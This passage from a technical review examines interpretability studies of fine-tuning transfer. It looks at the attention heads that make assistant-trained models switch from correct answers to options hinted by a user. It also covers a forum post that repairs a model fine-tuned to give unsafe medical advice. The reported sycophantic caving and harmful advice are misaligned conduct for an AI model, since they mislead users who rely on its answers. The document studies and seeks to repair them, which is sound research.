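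Different edges can also perform the same function, as different heads did in CodeLlama-13B's circuits for the box task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits for matching verbs to subjects, which differed depending on the prompts researchers used to find them. Edges specific to one group of prompts were still 94% to 99% as effective on the other groups as the edges common to all groups.

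### Freezing the shared components

To test whether the shared components caused the losses or were only correlated with them, Li and colleagues froze the weights of the components that two dissimilar tasks shared and trained the rest of the model on the first task. They then compared its performance on the second task with that of a model trained without freezing those components.

| Trained on → tested on | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2-0.5B |
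|---|---|---|
| Questions → translation | +45.74% | +84.34% |
| Sentiment → questions | +41.93% | +83.82% |
| Sentiment → translation | +7.91% | +77.99% |
| Translation → questions | +3.54% | +44.47% |
| Translation → sentiment | Not reported | +2.05% |

Freezing helped in all nine cases. These improvements are percentages of the damaged model's score, which can be very low, not of the performance it lost. For example, Llama-3.2-1B lost 91.54% of its score on KDE4 after training on SST-2, leaving about 8.5% of the original. A 7.91% improvement would raise that only to about 9.1%.

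Li and colleagues also didn't run a control in which they froze an equally large set of components that the tasks don't share. Freezing any large part of a model limits how much it can change, which could reduce the damage to other tasks. It could also reduce how well the model learns the first task, but they don't report its performance on that task. The results are consistent with changes to shared components causing some of the harm, but they don't show that those components matter more than others.

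### From shared circuitry to transfer

One explanation for transfer is that tasks share circuitry. If two tasks use some of the same heads, training on the first changes those heads and therefore changes performance on the second. This is plausible, but it isn't enough to predict whether performance will get better or worse. Predicting an improvement also requires assuming that a change that makes a head better for the first task makes it better for the second.

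Li and colleagues' results are evidence against making that assumption in general, because some pairs with similar overlap had large gains and others had large losses. The controlled mathematics experiment is also evidence against it. All three training runs started with the same model and the same problems, so any overlap between mathematics and another task, such as following instructions, was identical before training. Yet SFT lowered the IFEval score by at least 27 points, while RL left it almost unchanged. Initial overlap cannot explain this difference, which must come from what the training required or how strongly it changed the model.

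A plausible inference is that sharing makes it likely that training on one task will affect the other, while the direction depends on whether both tasks need the same thing from the shared part. For one small training step, this follows from the gradients. Let $g_{A,c}$ and $g_{B,c}$ be the gradients of the two tasks' losses with respect to the weights of component $c$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. A step of plain gradient descent on task A changes the loss on task B by approximately

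$$\Delta L_B\approx-\eta\sum_c g_{A,c}\cdot g_{B,c}.$$

A component contributes to this sum only if changing its weights would affect both tasks. The step lowers the loss on task B if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposite directions. The gradients change over the many steps of fine-tuning, so the formula doesn't predict the final result.

Cheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model of RL, in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. With a single training prompt $x$, the probability of choosing strategy $z$ on a new prompt $x'$ becomes

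$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z\mid x')\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(z\mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z\mid x)}\right]^{c}.$$

The exponent $c$ measures how much the model's representations of the two prompts overlap. Suppose there are two strategies, each with a 50% chance on both prompts, and training raises the first to 90% on the training prompt:

| Overlap $c$ | Chance of the first strategy on the new prompt | Chance of the second |
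|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

Greater overlap helps if the new prompt needs the first strategy and hurts if it needs the second. The formula assumes that training doesn't change the representations, and it measures overlap between representations of prompts, not between sets of heads. It therefore supports the logic of the inference but doesn't show that attention heads behave this way.

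### Sharing a method or sharing a topic

There is also behavioural evidence that the effect depends on what the two tasks require. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, fine-tuned five base models on worked solutions to probability or combinatorics problems. The solutions used either an invariant (a quantity that stays the same throughout a process) or double counting (counting the same collection in two ways).

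Each model was trained on one of four combinations of topic (combinatorics or probability) and method (invariants or double counting), then tested on the others. For example, the test on probability problems that call for an invariant compared training on combinatorics problems that use invariants (the same method) to training on probability problems that use double counting (the same topic). Each combination served as the test in turn, so the average difference between same-method and same-topic training couldn't come from one set of training problems being better overall.

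Training on the same method gave higher accuracy in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 points. In a second experiment with different topics and methods, it again gave higher accuracy in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 14.3 points. In the first experiment, training Qwen3-4B on the same topic with a different method lowered its accuracy by an average of 6.3 points, while training on the same method raised it by 9.9.

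Both kinds of training used worked solutions, so learning the format can't easily explain the difference. Similar wording can't easily explain it either, because problems on the same topic resembled the test problems more closely. But the study didn't examine the models' internals, so it doesn't show that problems with the same method use the same heads. The gain in box lookup from arithmetic training could have a similar explanation if both tasks depend on heads that retrieve an exact item from the prompt.

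### An experiment that would test the inference

Li and colleagues' freezing method could test the inference if researchers applied it to a helpful pair of tasks as well as a harmful one. Yelp and SST-2 would be suitable because both ask for the sentiment of a review:

1. Find the circuits for both datasets in the base model and identify the components they share.
2. Train one copy of the model on Yelp with correct labels, and another with "positive" and "negative" swapped.
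3. Repeat both runs with the shared components frozen, then with an equally large set of unshared components frozen.
4. Test every version on SST-2 with the correct labels.

The first step should check whether the circuits share function as well as edges. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures shared function by running one task's circuit on a second task and dividing its faithfulness there by the faithfulness of the second task's own circuit. A value near 1 would mean that the Yelp circuit is almost as faithful on SST-2 as SST-2's own circuit.

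Swapping the labels reverses what the model has to do but keeps the texts, the answer format and the initial overlap the same. If the inference is right, training with correct labels should improve performance on SST-2, and training with swapped labels should harm it. Freezing the shared components should shrink both effects more than freezing unshared ones. The frozen models must also learn Yelp equally well, since a model that has learned less would probably transfer less. If the improvement remained after the shared components were frozen, it would have to come from changes elsewhere in the model, perhaps ones that help it answer with a label.

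## How assistant training switches on heads that follow misleading hints

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. Afterwards, in chat format, the model often abandoned a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt hinted at a wrong one. They traced this to a few attention heads and argue that the base model already had these heads.

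### The hints and the measures

The questions come from a benchmark that Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) built for *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Each question has a version without a hint and a version that points to a wrong option. Gupta and colleagues mainly use four kinds of hint:

- Suggested answer: the user writes something like "I think the answer is B."
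- Prior commitment: the conversation contains a fake earlier turn in which the model answered B.
- Distractor fact: the prompt adds something irrelevant about B, such as which letter of the alphabet it starts with.
- Wrong example: the same question appears earlier in the prompt with B given as its answer.

Caving and susceptibility both measure the effect of a misleading hint. Caving is how often the model switches to the hinted option on questions it answers correctly without the hint. Susceptibility is how much the hint raises that option's probability. If a hint raises the probability of B from 5% to 30% but A is still the most likely answer, susceptibility is 0.25 and the model hasn't caved.

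The study covers six groups of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, along with their base models. In chat format, the assistant-trained models followed the misleading hint on 4% to 98% of questions, depending on the model and the hint.

### Resetting eight heads

For each model, Gupta and colleagues collected prompts on which a misleading hint made the model switch its answer. They reset one head at a time by replacing its output at the last token with its output on the same question without the hint. Then they took the eight heads whose resets had undone the most switches and reset them together on held-out prompts.

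| Model | Switches undone by resetting eight heads |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44% |

Random sets of eight heads undid at most 8% in the first three models. The Llama figure may be slightly too high, because a fifth of its test prompts were also used to select the heads.

The models use largely the same heads to follow all four kinds of hint. When the researchers chose heads using only three kinds of hint, resetting those heads still undid 81% to 98% of the switches caused by the fourth kind in Llama, and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B.

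This sharing could arise simply because every hint ends with the model choosing a letter, so heads that select the answer would matter for all of them. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes such heads, which copy whichever option they attend to. Replacing only their attention patterns with those from a prompt without persuasion, while leaving their values unchanged, undid much of the effect of persuasion. The main heads in that study have the same layer and head numbers as Gupta and colleagues' strongest heads in closely related Llama models and in OLMo-2-7B.

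Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, use a control to distinguish heads that select answers from heads that carry the user's opinion. They swap the letters of two options without giving any hint, so that the correct answer moves from D to B, for example. A head that selects answers should matter both in this control and when a user suggests B, while a head that carries the user's opinion should matter only when a user suggests B.

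In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects in both tests (correlation 0.85). Some earlier heads mattered mainly when the user had stated an opinion. Gupta and colleagues name Llama heads from both ranges of layers, so their circuit probably mixes heads that carry the hint with heads that select any answer, hinted or not.

Training a model to resist one kind of hint can also make it less sensitive to others. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to give the same reasoning whether or not the user suggested an answer. This reduced the effect of suggested answers by 86% on new tasks, and the effect of eight other biases by 37% on average. Reductions for those eight ranged from 71% for wrong examples to 5% for a bias towards whichever of two options comes first. A control model trained on its own answers to unbiased prompts showed a 12% reduction across the eight.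 A shared circuit could explain this transfer, but the study didn't examine the model's internals.

### Base models cave in plain text

A few months earlier, Gupta, Zhang, Jin and two other colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about base models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that hints made the Llama-3.1-8B base model switch answers only 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for its assistant-trained version. They concluded that assistant training largely shapes this weakness.

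Both models had received identical prompts, which sounds like a fair comparison. But a base model has had little or no training on the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. The later study therefore tested both models in plain text as well, on questions that both answered correctly without the hint:

| Model | Plain text, base → tuned (%) | Chat format, base → tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
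| Gemma-2-2B | 69.9 → 62.4 | 0.0 → 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5 → 25.1 | 2.0 → 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1 → 58.4 | 0.0 → 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 → 19.3 | 45.9 → 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8 → 7.8 | 20.5 → 14.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1 → 43.0 | 19.4 → 77.4 |

In chat format, assistant training seems to make four of the six models start caving to misleading hints. In plain text, caving rose only in OLMo-2-7B, and the increase was not significant when the researchers scored its written answers instead of the probabilities of the answer letters.

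Some of the comparisons in chat format rest on only 31 to 51 questions, because four of the base models answered just 11% to 16% correctly in that format. Even so, the Llama base model followed the misleading hint on none of its 40 questions in chat format, but on three quarters of its questions in plain text. This suggests that base models can follow hints but have little tendency to do so in a chat.

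Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence that the heads existed before assistant training. Of the ten heads that best carried a stated opinion, seven were the same in the Llama-3.1-8B base model and its assistant-trained version. The trained version's top ten had effects more than twice as large in that version as in the base model. Of the ten later heads that select answers, nine were the same, and the effects hardly changed.

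Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that training amplifies the opinion heads. However, they tested the base model in plain text and the trained model in chat format, so the difference in format could explain some of the increase.

### Copying weights instead of outputs

Resetting a head's output can't show whether training changed the head itself or only its inputs. Patching outputs from Goat-7B into Llama-7B has the same problem.

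Gupta and colleagues replaced the query and output weights of six heads in the assistant-trained model with the base model's weights and left everything else unchanged. If training had built the habit of following misleading hints into those weights, the replacement should have removed it.

The copy barely changed how often the models gave the hinted answer. The Tulu-3 SFT model, which also starts from Llama-3.1-8B, gave it on 80% of test prompts before the copy and 81% to 82% after. For the assistant-trained Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%. Copying the heads' key and value weights in Tulu-3, or a whole attention layer, also made little difference.

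To check that copying weights can change the behaviour at all, the researchers copied weights from the SFT model into the Llama base model:

| Weights copied into the base model | Hinted answers (%) | Correct without a hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 3 |
| MLP blocks of layers 0 and 1 | 57 | 22 |
| All of layers 0 to 11 | 90 | 72 |
| For comparison, the full SFT model | 80 | 74 |

The check works, but it replaces far more weights than copying six heads does, so it doesn't show how small an effect the six-head test could detect. It also suggests that the difference lies in what the six heads receive, because they are all in layers 15 to 20, and copying layers 0 to 11 changes their input but not their weights.

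Another experiment supports this. The researchers averaged the difference between the SFT and base models' activations at the last token in layer 12, using prompts without hints, and added that vector to the base model. The altered model gave the hinted answer on 87% of 120 test prompts, compared with 78% for the SFT model and 18% for the base model with a random vector added. The heads still had their base weights, so changing their inputs was enough to make the model follow hints. But without a hint, the altered model answered only 40% of the questions correctly, about half the SFT model's rate, so the vector didn't reproduce the whole effect of training.

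### How 200 examples produce the habit

The full Tulu-3 SFT model was trained on 939,000 examples. Gupta and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the Llama base model for 50 updates on about 200 of those examples, all generic and without hints. They repeated this with different samples and with 200 examples about code.

| Training | Hinted answers (%) | Switches undone by eight heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
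| 200 generic examples, three runs | 86–94 | 54–73 |
| 200 code examples, five runs | 81–91 | 37–58 |
| Full SFT | 80 | Not reported |

The eight heads are those already found in Meta's own assistant-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. Random sets undid at most 4% of the switches.

The percentages of hinted answers overstate how often the models follow misleading hints, because the test prompts were ones on which Meta's assistant model had followed the hint. The percentages also include questions the new models couldn't answer even without a hint. On 383 prompts chosen without regard to any model's answers, training on 200 generic examples still made the model as susceptible to hints as the full SFT model, at 0.47.

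One might suspect that the examples simply taught the base model to answer questions in a chat, which it has to do before it can give up a correct answer. An experiment without any training suggests that there is more to it. The researchers put eight ordinary exchanges before the question, either as chat turns or as the same text without the chat roles:

| Model and prompt | Correct without a hint (%) | Susceptibility | Caving |
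|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48 | 0.31 | 77% of 183 |
| Base, chat format | 3 | 0.06 | 0% of 11 |
| Base, chat format after eight chat turns | 25 | 0.14 | 46% of 97 |
| Base, chat format after the same text without roles | 14 | 0.04 | 0% of 53 |
| SFT model, chat format | 56 | 0.47 | 63% of 216 |

With the role-free text, the base model answered 53 prompts correctly and never followed the misleading hint. After the chat turns, it followed the hint on nearly half of the prompts it answered correctly in that condition. On the 41 prompts it answered correctly in both conditions, it followed the hint 19 times after the chat turns and never after the role-free text. The size of the effect is uncertain because those 41 prompts come from only 11 questions and the effect was weaker in Gemma-2-2B.

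The chat turns change no weights, so they can't have built new heads. Patching six of the circuit's heads undid 53% of the switches the chat turns caused. This evidence partly makes up for a missing control in the fine-tuning runs. Unlike the letter-counting experiments on revived abilities, those runs don't include a model that never had the mechanism.

The code result shows transfer between tasks that share little except the chat format. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether writing code uses the heads that follow hints, but the transfer could happen even if it doesn't. Training on code could change how the early layers process a chat, and those changes would then reach heads that writing code doesn't use.

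### Swapping attention patterns between training stages

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 have public checkpoints from before and after their last RL stage. Susceptibility was higher after RL in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of these increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. The increases were modest, between 0.009 and 0.116. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, whose weights changed 45 times less during RL than those of the 8-billion-parameter model.

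To test whether changed attention explains the increase, the researchers ran the same prompt through both checkpoints and saved every attention weight in six middle layers. They then reran one checkpoint using the other's attention weights in those layers. Each head read from the same positions as in the other checkpoint, but its own parameters determined what it copied.

They report the share of the difference that the swap moved:

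$$M=\frac{S_{\text{swapped}}-S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}}-S_{\text{own}}},$$

where $S$ is susceptibility and the donor is the checkpoint that supplies the attention weights. With invented numbers, if susceptibility is 0.40 before RL and 0.47 after it, and the earlier checkpoint reaches 0.45 with the later one's attention, then $M=0.05/0.07$, or 71%.

The table shows the results for suggested answers. The two figures in each cell come from swapping in each direction.

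| Layers swapped | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 72%, 73% | 61%, 62% |
| Layer 17 only | 68%, 64% | Not applicable |
| Six middle layers and layer 17 | 88%, 89% | Not applicable |
| Three layers with heads that attend to the hinted letter | −29%, −27% | 53%, 52% |

The middle layers are 10 to 15 in Tulu-3 and 12 to 17 in OLMo-2, just below the heads that attend to the hinted letter. Layer 17 in Tulu-3 contains the most important of the heads that affect the answer but mostly attend elsewhere.

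Any large disturbance might have changed the answers, so Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that the middle layers had to move more than twice as much of the difference as the best control set. Control sets could not include middle layers or layers with letter-reading heads. Tulu-3 failed this test because two random sets that included layer 17 moved 63% to 74% of the difference, as much as the middle layers did.

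The researchers then ran a second set of controls that also excluded layer 17. For each model, they drew 20 random sets of six layers and swapped them in both directions. All 80 results were below 30% in size. This is good evidence that swapping arbitrary layers doesn't have the same effect, but it doesn't undo the original failure, because the researchers decided to exclude layer 17 after seeing its effect and tested the new controls on the same questions. In Tulu-3, the middle layers are therefore one of at least two places through which the difference can pass.

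The researchers tested two kinds of hint that they hadn't used to find the circuit. In the three cases where there was a difference to explain, swapping the middle layers moved 48% to 78% of it. The study lists 13 preset rules that its results didn't meet, which makes the evidence easier to judge, although the log of these rules has no independent timestamps.

Swapping attention patterns, like copying a head's output, doesn't show which weights changed. Swapping only the queries moved 54% to 57% of the difference in OLMo-2 and 46% to 50% in Tulu-3. The researchers didn't separate the effect of new query weights from that of new inputs to those weights.

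### Limits outside multiple choice

The circuit has much less effect when the model has to write an answer. The researchers used open trivia questions in which the user states a wrong belief, and compared the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers. Resetting the circuit's heads undid 15.6% of the switches in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it undid 4 of 56 switches, one more than the best random set.

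Chen and colleagues found more overlap between tasks in the same Llama model. Eight of the ten heads that best carried an opinion in multiple-choice questions were also in the top ten for open trivia questions. They chose these heads from the layers before the model selects an answer, while Gupta and colleagues also included later heads, which may be more specific to choosing answer letters. This difference could explain why the two studies disagree, but neither tested it.

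Pressure without a suggested answer seems to involve a partly different set of heads. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of Chen and colleagues' top ten heads were the same as when the user suggested an answer. Several of the heads specific to this case encoded the original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. In Gupta and colleagues' related test, resetting the circuit undid 75% of the retractions in Gemma-2-2B but 44% in Llama, below the 50% threshold they had set in advance.

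Repairing the circuit is also not simple, because hints can be correct. Reducing Gemma-2-2B's attention to a suggested answer to a tenth of its original level removed 75% of the model's caving to wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy it gained from correct ones.

### Repairing a harmful fine-tune through 17 heads

A forum post from August 2026 reports a more selective repair of a model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. Its author started from work on function vectors, in which head outputs copied from a prompt that demonstrates a task make a model perform that task on an unrelated prompt. The author instead kept the prompt the same and copied head outputs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into its fine-tuned version.

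The search divided the model into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks. It ranked them by how much the fine-tuning had changed their weights, and tested the top 200 one at a time on multiple-choice medical questions. It then added the best ones to a set as long as the set kept improving and a science test didn't suffer. The final set was 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. A language model, which didn't know which version had written which answer, judged the answers to 36 new medical questions:

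| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful fine-tune | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| With the original outputs of 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| With three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

According to the post, the fine-tuning changed only MLP weights. If so, the 17 heads have identical weights in both models and their outputs differ only because their inputs do, so copying the heads' weights would repair nothing. The repair works by supplying results that the original model computed from undamaged inputs, which means the original model has to run alongside the harmful one.

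However, that description is hard to reconcile with the search. If only MLP weights had changed, every head would score zero in the ranking by weight change, and heads could have reached the top 200 only through ties. The fine-tuning may also have changed attention weights, but the post doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The controls are also limited. The author compared the 17 heads with 17 random components only on the multiple-choice score, not on written answers. Copying the heads' outputs also raised the score margin on the unrelated science test by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random components, so part of the effect may not be specific to medicine.

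A similar repair in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, after the author had tried 13 search settings. Each result comes from one fine-tuned model and one random seed, and no clinician checked the answers. The author calls the work exploratory.

The post also claims that the method can fix a harmful model but can't make the original model harmful. The evidence for the second part comes from a different intervention, which added a single vector to the original model and was tested on 15 questions. Testing this part would require copying the 17 heads' outputs from the harmful model into the original, which the author did not do.
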